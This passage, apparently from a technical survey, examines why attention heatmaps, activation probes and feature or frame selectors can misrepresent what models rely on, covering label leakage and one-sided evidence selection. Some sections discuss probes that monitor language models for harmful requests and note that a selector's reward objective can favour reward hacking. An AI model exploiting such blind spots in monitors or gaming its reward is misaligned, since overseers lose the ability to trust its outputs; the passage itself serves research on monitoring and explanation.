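The examples so far assume that a frame's vector describes only that frame. In a transformer, every layer adds information from other frames.

Return to the clip with the box in frame 4 and the logo in frame 1, and write each frame's content as (box, logo). Frame 4 is x₄ = (1, 0) and frame 1 is x₁ = (0, 1). Suppose the encoder copies the logo into frame 4's vector:

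h₄ = x₄ + x₁ = (1, 1)

If all the pooling weight falls on frame 4, then z = (1, 1). A classifier that uses only the logo coordinate gives a score of 1. If we erase the logo from the video and run the whole model again, h₄ becomes (1, 0) and the score drops to 0. The score depended entirely on frame 1, even though that frame had no pooling weight.

The result of a deletion test depends on where one deletes. Deleting frame 1's vector after the encoder changes nothing, since its weight was already zero. Deleting frame 4's vector at that stage removes the score. This doesn't show that the box matters, because covering the box in the original video leaves the score at 1 as long as the pooling weight stays on frame 4.

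If the encoder were linear, with hᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, we could write the pooled vector in terms of the original frames:

z = Σⱼ bⱼxⱼ, where bⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢMᵢⱼ

The heatmap shows the weights aᵢ, but the weights bⱼ describe the dependence on the input. Frame 1, for example, has a₁ = 0 but b₁ = 1. In a real encoder, the amount of mixing changes with the input and the operations are nonlinear, so a calculation like this is at best an approximation.

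Ordinary layers can produce such mixing. Pruthi and colleagues penalised an LSTM for attending to pronouns, which pushed it towards relying on mixing, but the recurrent layer that does the mixing is a standard one.

### Learning from a label for the whole slide

Much of the evidence on pooling comes from multiple-instance learning, where each collection of observations, called a bag, has a label but the individual observations do not. Under the standard assumption, a bag is positive if and only if it contains at least one positive observation, such as a malignant patch in a tissue slide. The model has to learn which patches matter, and researchers commonly use its attention weights to find out which ones it relies on.

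Ilse and colleagues first tested this on bags of handwritten digits, where a bag was positive if it contained a nine. In an example with 13 digits, the trained model put high weights on all the nines. This case is about as favourable as possible. The encoder processes each digit separately, so it does not mix information between digits, and almost nothing other than the nines predicts the label. A model that classifies new bags correctly is therefore very unlikely to be using anything else.

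Their results on real tissue are more mixed. The colon cancer dataset has 100 images, which count as positive if they contain epithelial cells, the type in which colon cancer begins. Attention pooling classified 90.4% of them correctly, against 86.0% for mean pooling and 82.4% for max pooling of the vectors. On 58 breast cancer images, attention was 74.5% accurate and the mean 74.1%. By AUC, attention was slightly worse, at 0.775 against 0.796 for the mean. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A variant of attention with an extra learned gate reached 0.799. With so few images these differences mean little, but they suggest that the breast cancer model gained little from its learned weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter stopped looking for explanations in their news classifiers for the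 same reason.

On a colon image, the heatmap largely matched the cells that experts had marked as epithelial. To draw it, Ilse and colleagues rescaled the weights:

a′ᵢ = (aᵢ − smallest weight) / (largest weight − smallest weight)

After this step, the brightest patch is always 1 and the darkest is always 0. The breast images have up to 672 patches, so equal weights would be about 0.0015 each. Even if the real weights ranged only from 0.0014 to 0.0016, the map would run from fully dark to fully bright, and a model close to plain averaging would look highly selective. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) also rescales within each slide, so colours can't be compared between slides. It presents its heatmaps as qualitative evidence reviewed by pathologists and does not claim that they validate the model patch by patch, which seems an appropriate limit.

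### Planted signals

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested whether popular models obey the standard multiple-instance assumption. They built artificial datasets, which they call algorithmic unit tests, where a model can fit the training data with either a rule that respects the assumption or one that violates it. The test data reverse the signal for the second rule, so a model that learned it does worse than chance.

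In the simplest test, each observation is a list of 16 numbers. Most observations are random background, but positive bags also contain one to four observations of a positive kind. In the training data, every negative bag contains a conspicuous marker, an observation whose numbers are all near −10. At test time the marker appears in the positive bags instead. This doesn't affect a model that detects positive observations, but a model that predicts "positive" unless it finds the marker gets every bag wrong.

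Ilse and colleagues' attention pooling had an AUC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in testing, where it misclassified every bag. It had learned to treat the absence of the marker as a sign of a positive bag. No heatmap of a positive training bag could reveal this, because the marker isn't in the bag, so there is no patch to colour. The attention weights must still add up to 1, and if they fell on the positive observations, the map would look entirely correct.

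In two further tests, a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of observation. One test includes the marker again. The other changes how often the kinds occur. Its negative bags contain one or two observations of a single kind in training and 35 to 40 in testing. The table gives the test AUC of four models.

| Model | Marker | Two kinds, with marker | Two kinds, changed frequency |
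|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net (maximum of separate scores) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| Attention pooling | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL (transformer that mixes observations) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL (infers a label for each observation) | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |

The results for mi-Net follow from the way it pools. It scores each observation separately and takes the highest score. Adding an observation can never lower this maximum, so mi-Net can't use the marker as evidence against a positive label. It also can't require two kinds together, because a bag with both kinds gets the higher of their two scores, and so does a bag with only the higher-scoring kind.

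Attention pooling has no such restriction, so it can learn both the combination and the forbidden rule. It probably fails the changed-frequency test because it averages. Forty observations of one kind push the pooled vector much further towards that kind than one or two do. Attention pooling can therefore lose a count the task requires, as in the clip with five events, and its output can also change with a count it should ignore.

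These tests are deliberately harsh. The marker is extreme and predicts the training label perfectly, so training favours using it. Raff and Holt also warn that passing proves little, since a method designed to ignore the standard assumption passed the first test. Still, the failures show that attention pooling does not by itself make a model follow the rule that its heatmap seems to illustrate. Real slides also contain shortcuts, such as artefacts and differences in staining.

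Many medical tasks arguably don't satisfy the standard assumption. *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of predicting survival, where a strong immune response is evidence for survival and an aggressive tumour is evidence against it. A model for this task should weigh both. Because attention weights are never negative, they give an even less complete account of such a model.

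### Heatmaps of tissue slides

Hense and colleagues illustrate the problem with a slide of a head and neck tumour that their model wrongly classified as not infected with the virus HPV. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's score back through the network to give each patch a positive or negative share. The resulting map showed evidence for infection at the edge of the tumour and more evidence against it inside. A pathologist found a high density of lymphocytes at the edge, a known but not universal sign of HPV in these tumours. The attention map did not separate the two regions or show why the model's answer was negative.

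At the pooling step, the technique treats the attention weights as constants and divides the relevance R of each coordinate d in proportion to what each patch put into it:

Rₖd = R(z_d) × aₖhₖd / Σᵢ aᵢhᵢd

For a linear classifier, summing this over a patch's coordinates gives aₖgₖ, the weighted contribution from the logo example. Because the method treats the weights as constants, a patch gets no credit for reducing the weights of other patches. Hense and colleagues report that their maps were more faithful than those from earlier methods on four sets of real slides, with the largest gains for transformers that predict biomarkers.

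People still use attention maps partly because they take little compute. A slide often has more than 10,000 patches, and removing them one at a time means running the model once for each, while a single run produces all the attention weights.

Recent work in pathology gives reasons not to read too much into attention maps. *ReaMIL* (2026) points out that the patches with the most attention may be redundant or partly spurious. They may not be enough for the prediction, and the rest of the slide may predict the label just as well. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) adds that a heatmap does not explain how the model combines evidence from different regions. Similarly, a box-and-logo model that requires both cues and one that accepts either could produce identical maps with two bright frames.

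Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) state in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* that attention-based explanations do not faithfully capture how these models decide. It is hard to tell how often that is true in practice. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that hardly anyone has investigated whether the heatmaps are valid, although pathologists use them to check models and to look for new biomarkers.

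### Pooling in probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of another model, whose parameters stay fixed. A language model has one activation vector per token at each layer, so a probe that classifies a whole text has to pool those vectors.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six pooling methods in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes used one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that might lead to significant harm. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets, including medical notes and dialogues. Learned attention did best on the development datasets, with an average AUC above 0.95, but it was only slightly better than softmax and mean pooling. On the separate test datasets, softmax scored slightly higher than attention. Mean pooling did best when there was little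 training data, as one might expect, since it has no weights to learn.

Using only the last token consistently performed poorly in this study. Taking the maximum, either over single tokens or over averages of 40 consecutive tokens, did relatively well on one set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that specific words may reveal the stakes in that dataset, whereas in other datasets the stakes depend on the whole conversation.

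Other studies have had better results with the last position. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that the last position separated true from false answers and positive from negative reviews better than max pooling in all three language models tested. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained linear probes on the final position of multiple-choice questions, just before the model answers. With two options per question, these probes identified the correct one with AUCs of 0.894, 0.948 and 0.992 on three datasets. To detect unsafe responses, they instead averaged over the tokens of the response, getting AUCs of 0.965 and 0.886 on two datasets.

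The conflict over the last token probably comes from differences in where the information is. A model that has to choose an option at the next token needs to have gathered the relevant information at the current one. But nothing requires it to gather an assessment of the stakes at the last token of an ordinary conversation.

Length causes a different problem, because an attention probe may find one revealing token in a short text but miss it in a long one. Suppose that token has an attention score of 7 and all others score 0. Its weight is 0.92 in a text of 100 tokens, but only 0.10 in a text of 10,000, because the small weights of the others add up. Mean pooling gives it a weight of just 0.0001 in the longer text, while max pooling is unaffected by length.

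Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, met this problem when they trained probes on short requests for help with cyberattacks and applied them to long inputs. They also found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Their alternative, MultiMax, processes each token's activation with a small network to get yⱼ, takes the highest score under each of H learned vectors, and adds these up:

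score = Σ over h of the largest vₕ·yⱼ

This was more accurate on long inputs than earlier designs such as mean pooling. It is not clear from the formula alone why false alarms should become rarer. Like mi-Net's score, this score can only stay the same or rise as tokens are added to the end of a text, so a longer harmless text has more chances to score high.

For image models, the case for learned attention is stronger. Models trained to reconstruct missing patches spread useful information over many patch vectors, so a probe that uses a single summary vector misses much of it. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) proposes a probe with several attention maps, each of which fills its own part of the pooled vector. This probe consistently beat linear probes. Maps that focused more closely on the object also contributed more to accuracy, which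 the paper takes as a sign that the probe isn't using shortcuts such as water to recognise a fish. But the transformer has already mixed information between patches, so the fish's patch vectors may still carry information about the water.

### What a token heatmap shows

Researchers often display a probe's result by colouring each token according to its score, w·hᵢ. For a linear probe with mean pooling, these scores, each divided by the number of tokens n, add up exactly to the probe's total score, apart from a constant. The coloured text then shows exactly how the probe combined the activations, but not how the words produced those activations.

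Sarfati and colleagues note that each activation already contains compressed and filtered information from the preceding tokens. In the text "My father swallowed the whole bottle. What should I do?", a probe for high-stakes conversations might give its highest score to the final question mark, because the activation there can reflect everything before it, including "swallowed" and "bottle". The score would not mean that the question mark, or even the second sentence, is dangerous. The same question mark after "My father bought the whole set" might get a low score.

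In a language model that processes text from left to right, an activation can't depend on later tokens, so a high probe score on the fifth token must come from the first five. The score doesn't show which of the five matter. In an encoder that reads in both directions, the score could come from any token in the text. Finding the words responsible requires changing words in the text, running the language model again to get new activations, and comparing the probe's scores.

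An attention probe has both a weight and a score for each token, so a map of either one omits half of the calculation. A MultiMax map highlights at most one token per learned vector, even when a second token scored nearly as high.

Even a perfect map of what a probe relies on may not show what information the language model uses for its own answer. Sadeghi and Becker compared the direction in activation space that best detects a concept with the direction that best changes the model's behaviour when added to its activations. For truthfulness and sentiment, the two directions differed in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept tested. A probe can therefore detect a concept accurately from a direction that is not the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

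## When the choice of frames gives away the answer

Attention and pooling make it hard to tell what the predictor uses, because every observation can contribute to the pooled vector. With hard selection, a predictor that receives only frames 4 and 5 can't read the other eight, so those two frames seem to explain its answer.

The selector has usually processed the whole video, so its choice of frames can depend on anything in it. If the predictor can tell which frames the selector kept, that choice alone can give away the answer, whatever the frames show. Researchers call this encoding or leakage.

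### Ten blank frames

Suppose a dataset has ten classes, numbered 1 to 10. Each clip has ten blank frames and a soundtrack in which a voice reads out the class number. The selector receives both, but the predictor receives only the frames that the selector keeps. For class k, the selector keeps frame k and replaces each of the others with a "removed" marker.

For class 7, the predictor receives six markers, one blank frame and three more markers. It can learn that a frame in seventh place means class 7 and will then be right every time, even though every frame is blank.

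The predictor does rely on the selection here. If we made the selector keep frame 3 instead, the answer would change to 3. But only the frame's position matters, so we could swap the blank image for a picture of a horse without changing the answer. With real footage, such a code is harder to notice. The seventh frame might show a hand, and a viewer could easily think of a reason the hand was important.

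### Why joint training favours a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that some common training methods favour codes of this kind. They studied L2X and INVASE, which both train a selector and a predictor together. L2X keeps a fixed number of features, while INVASE decides separately for each feature whether to keep it. A feature can be a pixel, a word, a laboratory value or a video frame. Such methods maximise the average over the training data of

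log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s)

Here x is the input, y is the correct label, and s is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features the selector keeps. The function m hides the other features, for example by replacing them with a marker, and q is the predictor's probability for the correct label. R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of features kept, and λ sets its weight. L2X uses a fixed limit on the number of features instead of a penalty.

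The objective rewards correct predictions from few features, but it doesn't require the predictions to depend on the features' values. The selector can work out the label by itself, and the predictor can learn which label each choice of features stands for.

Lemma 1 of the paper covers tasks in which the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features. For these tasks, if the penalty rises with every added feature, the optimal selector keeps at most one feature per input.

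The proof counts how many different messages a selector can send through its choice of features. To identify one of K classes, the predictor needs log₂K bits. A selector that keeps at most one of D features has D + 1 choices, including keeping none. If K is no larger than D, each class can have its own choice, so the predictor can always be right. Any solution that keeps more features has a larger penalty and is no more accurate. When no single feature reveals the label, the optimal solution must therefore encode information about the label in the selector's choice.

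Jethani and colleagues extended the argument to uncertain labels, where each choice can encode class probabilities, such as 70% for one class and 30% for another. In video, a choice of 8 frames out of 128 can carry about 40 bits, far more than the two needed to indicate one of four answers.

An experiment with handwritten digits shows that a selector can also learn in practice to encode the answer in its choice of input. Each image has 784 pixels, and L2X could keep only one of them. The model that received this single pixel still classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that received the whole image. The value of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits nearly that well. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded its result in the position of the pixel it kept.

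Text models can fail in the same way. A selector trained jointly with its predictor on film reviews could keep only a comma from every positive review and only a full stop from every negative one. The predictor would learn which label each mark stands for, and the rationale, as the selected words are known, would contain none of the reviewer's opinions. Compaction, which removes the dropped words and closes the gaps, would not destroy this code, because a comma differs from a full stop in any position. It is a warning sign if the discarded words still predict the label, but they would also do so if the reviewer had expressed the same opinion twice and the selector had kept one instance.

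### Features that decide what else matters

A control-flow feature determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. The control-flow feature is the level of troponin in the blood, which indicates injury to the heart. If the level is abnormal, a heart scan is informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful.

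A selector trained jointly with the predictor can keep the heart scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, depending on their troponin level. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from the kind of image it receives, so it doesn't need the value. A doctor would see a sensible image beside each prediction and no sign that the blood test had affected the prediction.

Lemma 2 in the same paper generalises this example. If each branch of a decision uses a different set of features, the optimal selector leaves out any feature that only determines the branch. Keeping it would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. In a cookery video, a caption might show which of two recipes the cook is following. A selector could use the caption to choose which later steps to keep, then leave the caption out.

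In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) measured how often selectors miss such features, which they call switch features. In three of their artificial datasets, each input is a list of eleven random numbers, and the sign of the eleventh determines which of the others affect the label. The eleventh number therefore matters for every input, but INVASE selected it only about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%.

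A rate near one half has a simple explanation. INVASE replaces a dropped value with zero. It can keep the eleventh number when that number is positive and drop it when it is negative, and the predictor can learn to treat zero as negative. Ellinson and colleagues proved that a system can drop a switch feature without loss at least as often as the switch is in its most common state. If a café's profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather, and 80% of days are warm, the explanation can leave out the temperature on 80% of days.

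This one error accounted for nearly all the important features INVASE missed in these tests. INVASE found between 83% and 90% of the important features, and at least 99.8% after Ellinson and colleagues corrected its treatment of the eleventh number by hand.

### A predictor that has not learned the code

Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X to detect encoding by testing a selector's choices on an independent predictor. For each training example, EVAL-X keeps or drops each feature at random with equal probability and trains the predictor on what remains. The pattern of gaps is unrelated to the label, so the predictor can learn only from the values. After training, it receives the features the selector chose, and its accuracy shows how well their values predict the label. A predictor trained on the selector's own choices could also learn to infer the label from the pattern of gaps.

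The table shows each method's accuracy on the digits, measured with its own predictor and with EVAL-X. BASE-X is a joint method that Jethani and colleagues built for comparison, and REAL-X is their proposed remedy.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's performance falls almost to chance, as expected if the pixel's position gave away the answer. BASE-X encoded the digits 1 and 7 by keeping a few pixels or none. The result for INVASE is harder to interpret because INVASE kept mostly the same pixels for every digit.

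A low EVAL-X score can also mean that the evaluator is inaccurate. If each of 784 pixels has a 50% chance of being present, the evaluator nearly always trains on between 350 and 434 pixels. It practically never trains on just one, so its prediction from a single pixel is an extrapolation. That can't explain how L2X reached 96.0%, but it could matter when the gap is smaller. On data with eleven features, Jethani and colleagues could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. EVAL-X's AUCs were at most 0.03 lower than theirs. For a video selector that keeps 8 of 128 frames, it would be better to train the evaluator on random sets of about eight frames.

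REAL-X uses the same idea during training. Its predictor learns from random subsets of the input, and its selector learns to find small subsets from which that predictor gives the correct label a high probability. Because the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, it can't learn to infer the label from which features were selected. REAL-X selected the switch feature every time in Jethani and colleagues' tests, and its accuracy on that feature was also perfect in Ellinson and colleagues' tests.

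REAL-X also has drawbacks. Its predictor must handle a vast number of possible subsets, and REAL-X selected somewhat more irrelevant features than INVASE on Jethani and colleagues' artificial data. Two radiologists strongly preferred its selections on 50 chest X-rays, ranking them 1.08 out of 4 on average, but their preference is evidence that the selections are plausible and can't show that they don't encode the answer.

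A high EVAL-X score doesn't rule out encoding either. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes two ways to construct explanations for film reviews that use nothing from the prediction model except its predicted label. One kind scored above the cutoff for detecting encoding at every length from 10 to 100 tokens, and the other did so from 50 tokens upwards. A likely reason is that any predictor, including an independent one, can use words that generally go with a label as evidence for that label. EVAL-X can detect an arbitrary code, but a selector can still pass by starting from an answer and choosing words that match it.

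### A definition of leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, gave a definition that doesn't depend on any particular predictor. A selector has no label leakage if, for every possible selection,

p(label | kept values) = p(label | kept values, and the selector chose them)

Knowing that the selector chose the frames should not change the probability of any label. In the example with blank frames, a blank seventh frame by itself leaves all ten classes equally likely, but once we know that the selector chose it, class 7 is certain.

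Feature leakage is the same problem for the values that the selector dropped. A selector has no feature leakage if

p(dropped values | kept values) = p(dropped values | kept values, and the selector chose them)

Oosterhuis and colleagues illustrate both kinds with two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is their sum.

| First feature | Second feature | What the selector keeps | Label |
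|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first feature = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second feature = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second feature = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The selector keeps something different in each row, so a predictor that has learned the table can recover both features and the sum. Without the code, someone who knows only that the first feature is 1 can't tell whether the sum is 1 or 2. This selection looks more convincing than a blank frame because the kept values affect the label.

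Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selector has no leakage of either kind if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values in that selection, so that changing a dropped value doesn't make the choice more or less likely. One case where such a change affects the probability is enough to prove leakage, but proving there is none means ruling out every such case.

Most video selectors fail this condition. A top-k selector that keeps frame 4 reveals that the frames it dropped had lower scores. If frame 9 had matched the question better, the selector would have kept it instead. Uniform sampling passes because its choice never depends on what the frames show. A selector that fails the condition reveals information through its choice, but the predictor may not use it.

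REAL-X has no guarantee under this definition, since its selector reads the whole input before choosing. Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a method called SUWR, short for sequential unmasking without reversion, which prevents leakage by limiting what the selector can read:

1. The selector starts with every feature hidden, so its first choice follows the same rule for every input.
2. It reads the features it has uncovered and uses only those to decide whether to stop or what to uncover next.
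3. It passes on everything it has uncovered and can't take anything back.

A dropped feature can't influence the choice if the selector never reads it. A video selector that worked this way would open frames one or a few at a time and pass every frame it opened to the model. It could not scan the whole recording first, as most current selectors do, so it might miss a short event that a scan would have found.

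### Replacing gaps with random values

Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training but try to hide which features the selector dropped. Their method, also called Hide&Seek, gives the predictor a mixture for each feature i:

zᵢ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)rᵢ

Here xᵢ is the real value, rᵢ is a random value of the same feature from the dataset, and mᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that the selector sets. If mᵢ is 0, the predictor receives an ordinary value that carries no information about this input. In the example with blank frames, each dropped frame would become another blank frame, so the predictor could not tell which frame the selector had kept.

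The method's median accuracy on the switch feature was 100%, and its accuracy stayed above 99.4% on average when Ellinson and colleagues correlated all the features at levels up to 0.9. On credit-card records with a switch feature, Hide&Seek had F1 scores of 71 to 81 out of 100 for finding the right features, and INVASE had 57 to 74. But in one test on the same records without a switch, Hide&Seek scored 67 and INVASE 100.

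Ellinson and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes that the selector keeps or replaces each feature completely, and that the replacements fit the features it kept. The working version instead draws each replacement independently and mixes it with the feature's real value. It also counts a feature as unimportant if mᵢ is below 0.5, even though a feature with mᵢ = 0.4 still passes on 40% of its value.

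Good replacements would be hard to make for video, because neighbouring frames look alike and a random frame from another recording would stand out. The predictor could then identify the real frames and learn to infer the answer from their positions. To avoid this, the system would have to generate frames that fit the surrounding footage. Even perfect replacements would not stop a selector from keeping only frames that favour one answer, because those frames are real and reach the predictor unchanged.

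### Keeping only the evidence for one answer

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, analysed this kind of leakage in explanation methods that score features for or against a chosen class. In one of their examples, a hospital note says the patient "denies chest pain". Given the full note, the patient's chance of readmission might be 55%. If the explanation omits "denies", the patient appears to have chest pain, and the chance might seem to be 80%. Every word in the explanation comes from the note, but the selection makes readmission look too likely.

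If the chosen class is the true label, the selected features can predict that label better on average than the complete input does, which means the selection has added information. If the chosen class is the model's own prediction, this can't happen on average, because the prediction was computed from the input. But for individual inputs, the selection can still make the predicted class look more likely than the complete input justifies.

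They instead prefer features that keep every class's probability close to its value on the complete input. In the hospital example, a selection that preserved the 55% figure would have to include "denies" or something else that balanced the mention of chest pain.

The same thing can happen with a frozen video predictor. Suppose a person opens a box in frames 4 and 5 and closes it in frame 9, and the question is whether the box is open at the end. A selector whose own prediction is "yes" might keep frames 4, 5 and 6. The predictor then answers "yes" and does rely on those frames, which all show an open box. The selector has left out frame 9, which would have corrected the answer, even though it isn't using its choice of frames as a code. A useful check is to compare the predictor's confidence on the selected frames with its confidence on the whole clip, or on as many frames as it can process.

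### When a video selector can use a code

An arbitrary code works only if the predictor can detect which frames were chosen and has learned what that choice means. Masking makes the choice easy to detect because it leaves each kept frame in its original place. Timestamps also make it easy to detect, even after compaction.

Without timestamps, compaction would stop the code in the blank-frame example from working, since the predictor would receive a single blank image for every class. Real footage may still reveal a frame's position, for instance through a clock on the wall or fading daylight. The number of frames can also carry information if the selector can vary it, and so can their order. Eight frames have 40,320 possible orders, enough to encode about 15 bits, so putting the frames back in chronological order is safer.

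A predictor trained jointly with the selector can learn a code in which the choice of frames signals the answer. Even a frozen predictor, which can't learn a new code, may already be able to use some signals. If the question is in which minute a goal was scored, a selector could keep eight frames of empty grass, all with timestamps from minute 12, and a predictor that reads timestamps might well answer "minute 12". For questions about times or counts, a useful test is to change the timestamps or the number of frames while keeping the images the same.

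### Selectors that start from a likely answer

Many recent video selectors work with frozen predictors, so one-sided evidence is a greater concern for them than a private code. The reinforcement-learning method of Chang and colleagues shows how training could encourage it. They show that the ideal selector under the answer-likelihood reward chooses a set of frames I with probability proportional to

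prior(I) × P(correct answer | I)^(1/β)

The prior is the probability of choosing I under the version of the selector trained on human labels, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that version. Suppose two sets of frames are equally likely under the prior, but the predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 from the first and 0.9 from the second. The ideal selector chooses the second set 1.5 times as often as the first when β = 1, and about 58 times as often when β = 0.1. This holds even if the complete video supports a probability of only 0.6, so the objective can favour frames that make the answer look more certain than it is.

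The true answer is available during training but not when the system is in use. To come close to the ideal, the selector has to infer the likely answer from the video and the question. If it infers the wrong answer, it may choose frames that support that answer. Chang and colleagues intend the penalty to prevent reward hacking, or raising the reward in ways that defeat its purpose. The penalty draws the selector towards frames that people consider important, but it doesn't require those frames to represent both sides.

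The selector also works with predictors it wasn't trained with, which is good evidence that it doesn't share a private code with its training predictor. With eight frames per video, the multimodal model InternVL-3 scored 62.4% on Video-MME whether the selector had been trained with InternVL-3 or Qwen2.5-VL. This doesn't rule out one-sided evidence, which would also transfer, since footage of an open box suggests an open box to any competent model.

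Other selectors use candidate answers openly. *Reason First, Retrieve What Matters* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HypoKFS, which needs no additional training. A frozen model first answers a multiple-choice question from uniformly sampled frames. If its most likely option has a probability of at least 0.8, HypoKFS returns that answer, and the choice of frames can't have leaked it because the sampling was uniform. Otherwise, HypoKFS keeps the smallest group of leading options whose probabilities add up to at least 0.8 and looks for frames that distinguish between them.

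To do this, an image-text model scores how well each frame matches the question combined with each remaining option. With two options left, A and B, the score for choosing the first frame is the difference

D = |match with A − match with B|

Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a frame that favours B counts as much as one that favours A. After choosing a frame, HypoKFS also gives less weight to the options that the frame supports. Both features reduce the risk that HypoKFS will just select frames that support its first guess.

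HypoKFS drops the options outside the leading group from its search. Suppose the first pass gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. A and B together reach 0.85, so only they stay in the search. A frame that matches A at 0.30 and B at 0.20 then scores 0.10. A frame that matches both at 0.21 scores zero, even if it would match C at 0.35, so if C is correct, the best evidence for it gets no weight in this first choice.

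Hu and colleagues acknowledge that options with a very low initial probability may receive little attention. On Video-MME, the correct option was among the top two after the first pass for 89.4% of questions. A lower-ranked option can recover in a later round, because the frozen model reconsiders all the options, but only if frames chosen for another purpose happen to support it.

Accuracy, the main measure in both papers, can't show how often one-sided selection occurs. A selector that picks frames to support its guess will raise accuracy as long as most of its guesses are right. A more direct test would give HypoKFS a deliberately wrong set of leading options, leave the question and the predictor unchanged, and record how often the final answer comes from that set.

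## Whether selected frames help, and whether the question needs them

Papers on frame selection mostly judge a selector by the accuracy of the answers that follow. A selector's usefulness is the accuracy it adds over a simple rule that keeps the same number of frames:

usefulness = accuracy with selected frames − accuracy with uniform or random frames

If a predictor gets 62% of questions right from eight selected frames and 56% from eight uniformly sampled ones, the selector's usefulness is 6 percentage points. This figure can change with a different selector, predictor or set of questions.

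A gain in accuracy from selected frames shows that they help on average, but not what the predictor relies on in them or why the selector chose them. *Select, Compress, Reinvest* (Khatri, 2026) compared selected and uniform frames on 412 questions about videos in a benchmark's ten-minute category. The selected frames turned 69 wrong answers into right ones and 37 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of 7.8 points. On the other 306 questions, the predictor was right with both sets of frames or wrong with both. A reader shown eight frames beside a single answer can't tell from the average whether those frames improved the answer, spoiled it or made no difference.

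Even when the selected frames improve an answer, the viewer may credit the wrong frame. In the ten-frame clip, if the predictor uses only the logo, frames 1, 4 and 5 will easily outperform the uniformly sampled frames 2, 5 and 9, but the viewer will credit the frames that show the box.

The frames can matter even when a selector gives no gain over uniform sampling. In Khatri's study, uniform sampling and two selectors that use the question all had an accuracy of 72.49% on 15-second clips. There was one candidate frame per second, so any reasonable choice of eight covered most of the clip. The predictor may have relied on the frames for all of those answers.

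### What a fair comparison keeps the same

A new selector often comes with its own image-text model and frame resolution and a newer predictor, any of which could explain an improvement over an older system. A fair comparison therefore gives every selection rule the same relevance scores, number of frames, resolution and predictor.

Resolution matters because a system can shrink its frames to fit in more of them. In Khatri's tests with Qwen3-VL-8B, roughly halving the visual detail of each frame changed accuracy by at most 0.44 points. Using sixteen of these less detailed frames instead of eight then added 1.6 to 3.0 points. A selector that did this would seem better at choosing frames even if the improvement came only from using more of them.

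Figures from different papers are hard to compare even when the set-ups look alike. Khatri compared the gains of three selectors with those in an earlier paper that used the same family of predictor, frame count and image-text model. The gains differed by 0.07 to 3.74 points, and plain uniform sampling scored 28.08% on the LVBench benchmark in one study and 34.54% in the other. Differences in prompts, video decoding or how answers were read might explain this. A claimed two-point advantage over another paper's figure is therefore weak evidence that a selector is better.

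Random frames are a useful second baseline, but the draw should be stratified, with one random frame from each of k equal stretches of the video. With k = 8, eight unrestricted draws from a long video leave nearly three stretches empty on average, so a selector could beat them just by spreading its frames out. If the selector beats a stratified draw, its scores probably add something beyond coverage.

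One random draw can also be lucky, so a comparison needs several seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). *PEEK* (Steunou, Filali Razzouki and colleagues, 2026) used stratified random frames but only one seed. It also found that two evaluation runs of the same captioning model differed by about 1.6 points on identical frames, and dropped the affected comparison. So all the arms of an experiment should run in the same software environment.

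Khatri found another hazard in a faulty version of Tang and colleagues' Adaptive Keyframe Sampling, which repeatedly halves the video and divides the frame budget among the parts. Five rounds produce 32 parts, so with a budget of eight frames, each part's share rounded down to zero. Khatri's code then filled all eight places with the top-scoring frames, making the method almost identical to top-k selection. Correcting the fault replaced about 99.5% of the selected frames but changed accuracy on LVBench by only 0.07 points.

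Khatri noticed the fault by checking the overlap between the frames chosen by two supposedly different methods, and found it was 98.5%. Accuracy alone would never have revealed the fault. The case also shows that two selectors can be equally useful while giving the predictor almost entirely different frames.

### Gains over uniform sampling

With these conditions fixed, selection still helps a good deal on long videos. Khatri tested rules that all used one image-text model, LongCLIP, to pick eight frames for Qwen3-VL-8B. The best-known of the rules is top-k. Another is orthogonal matching pursuit, or OMP, an algorithm from 1993 that Khatri applied without changes. At each step it chooses the frame i with the largest value of

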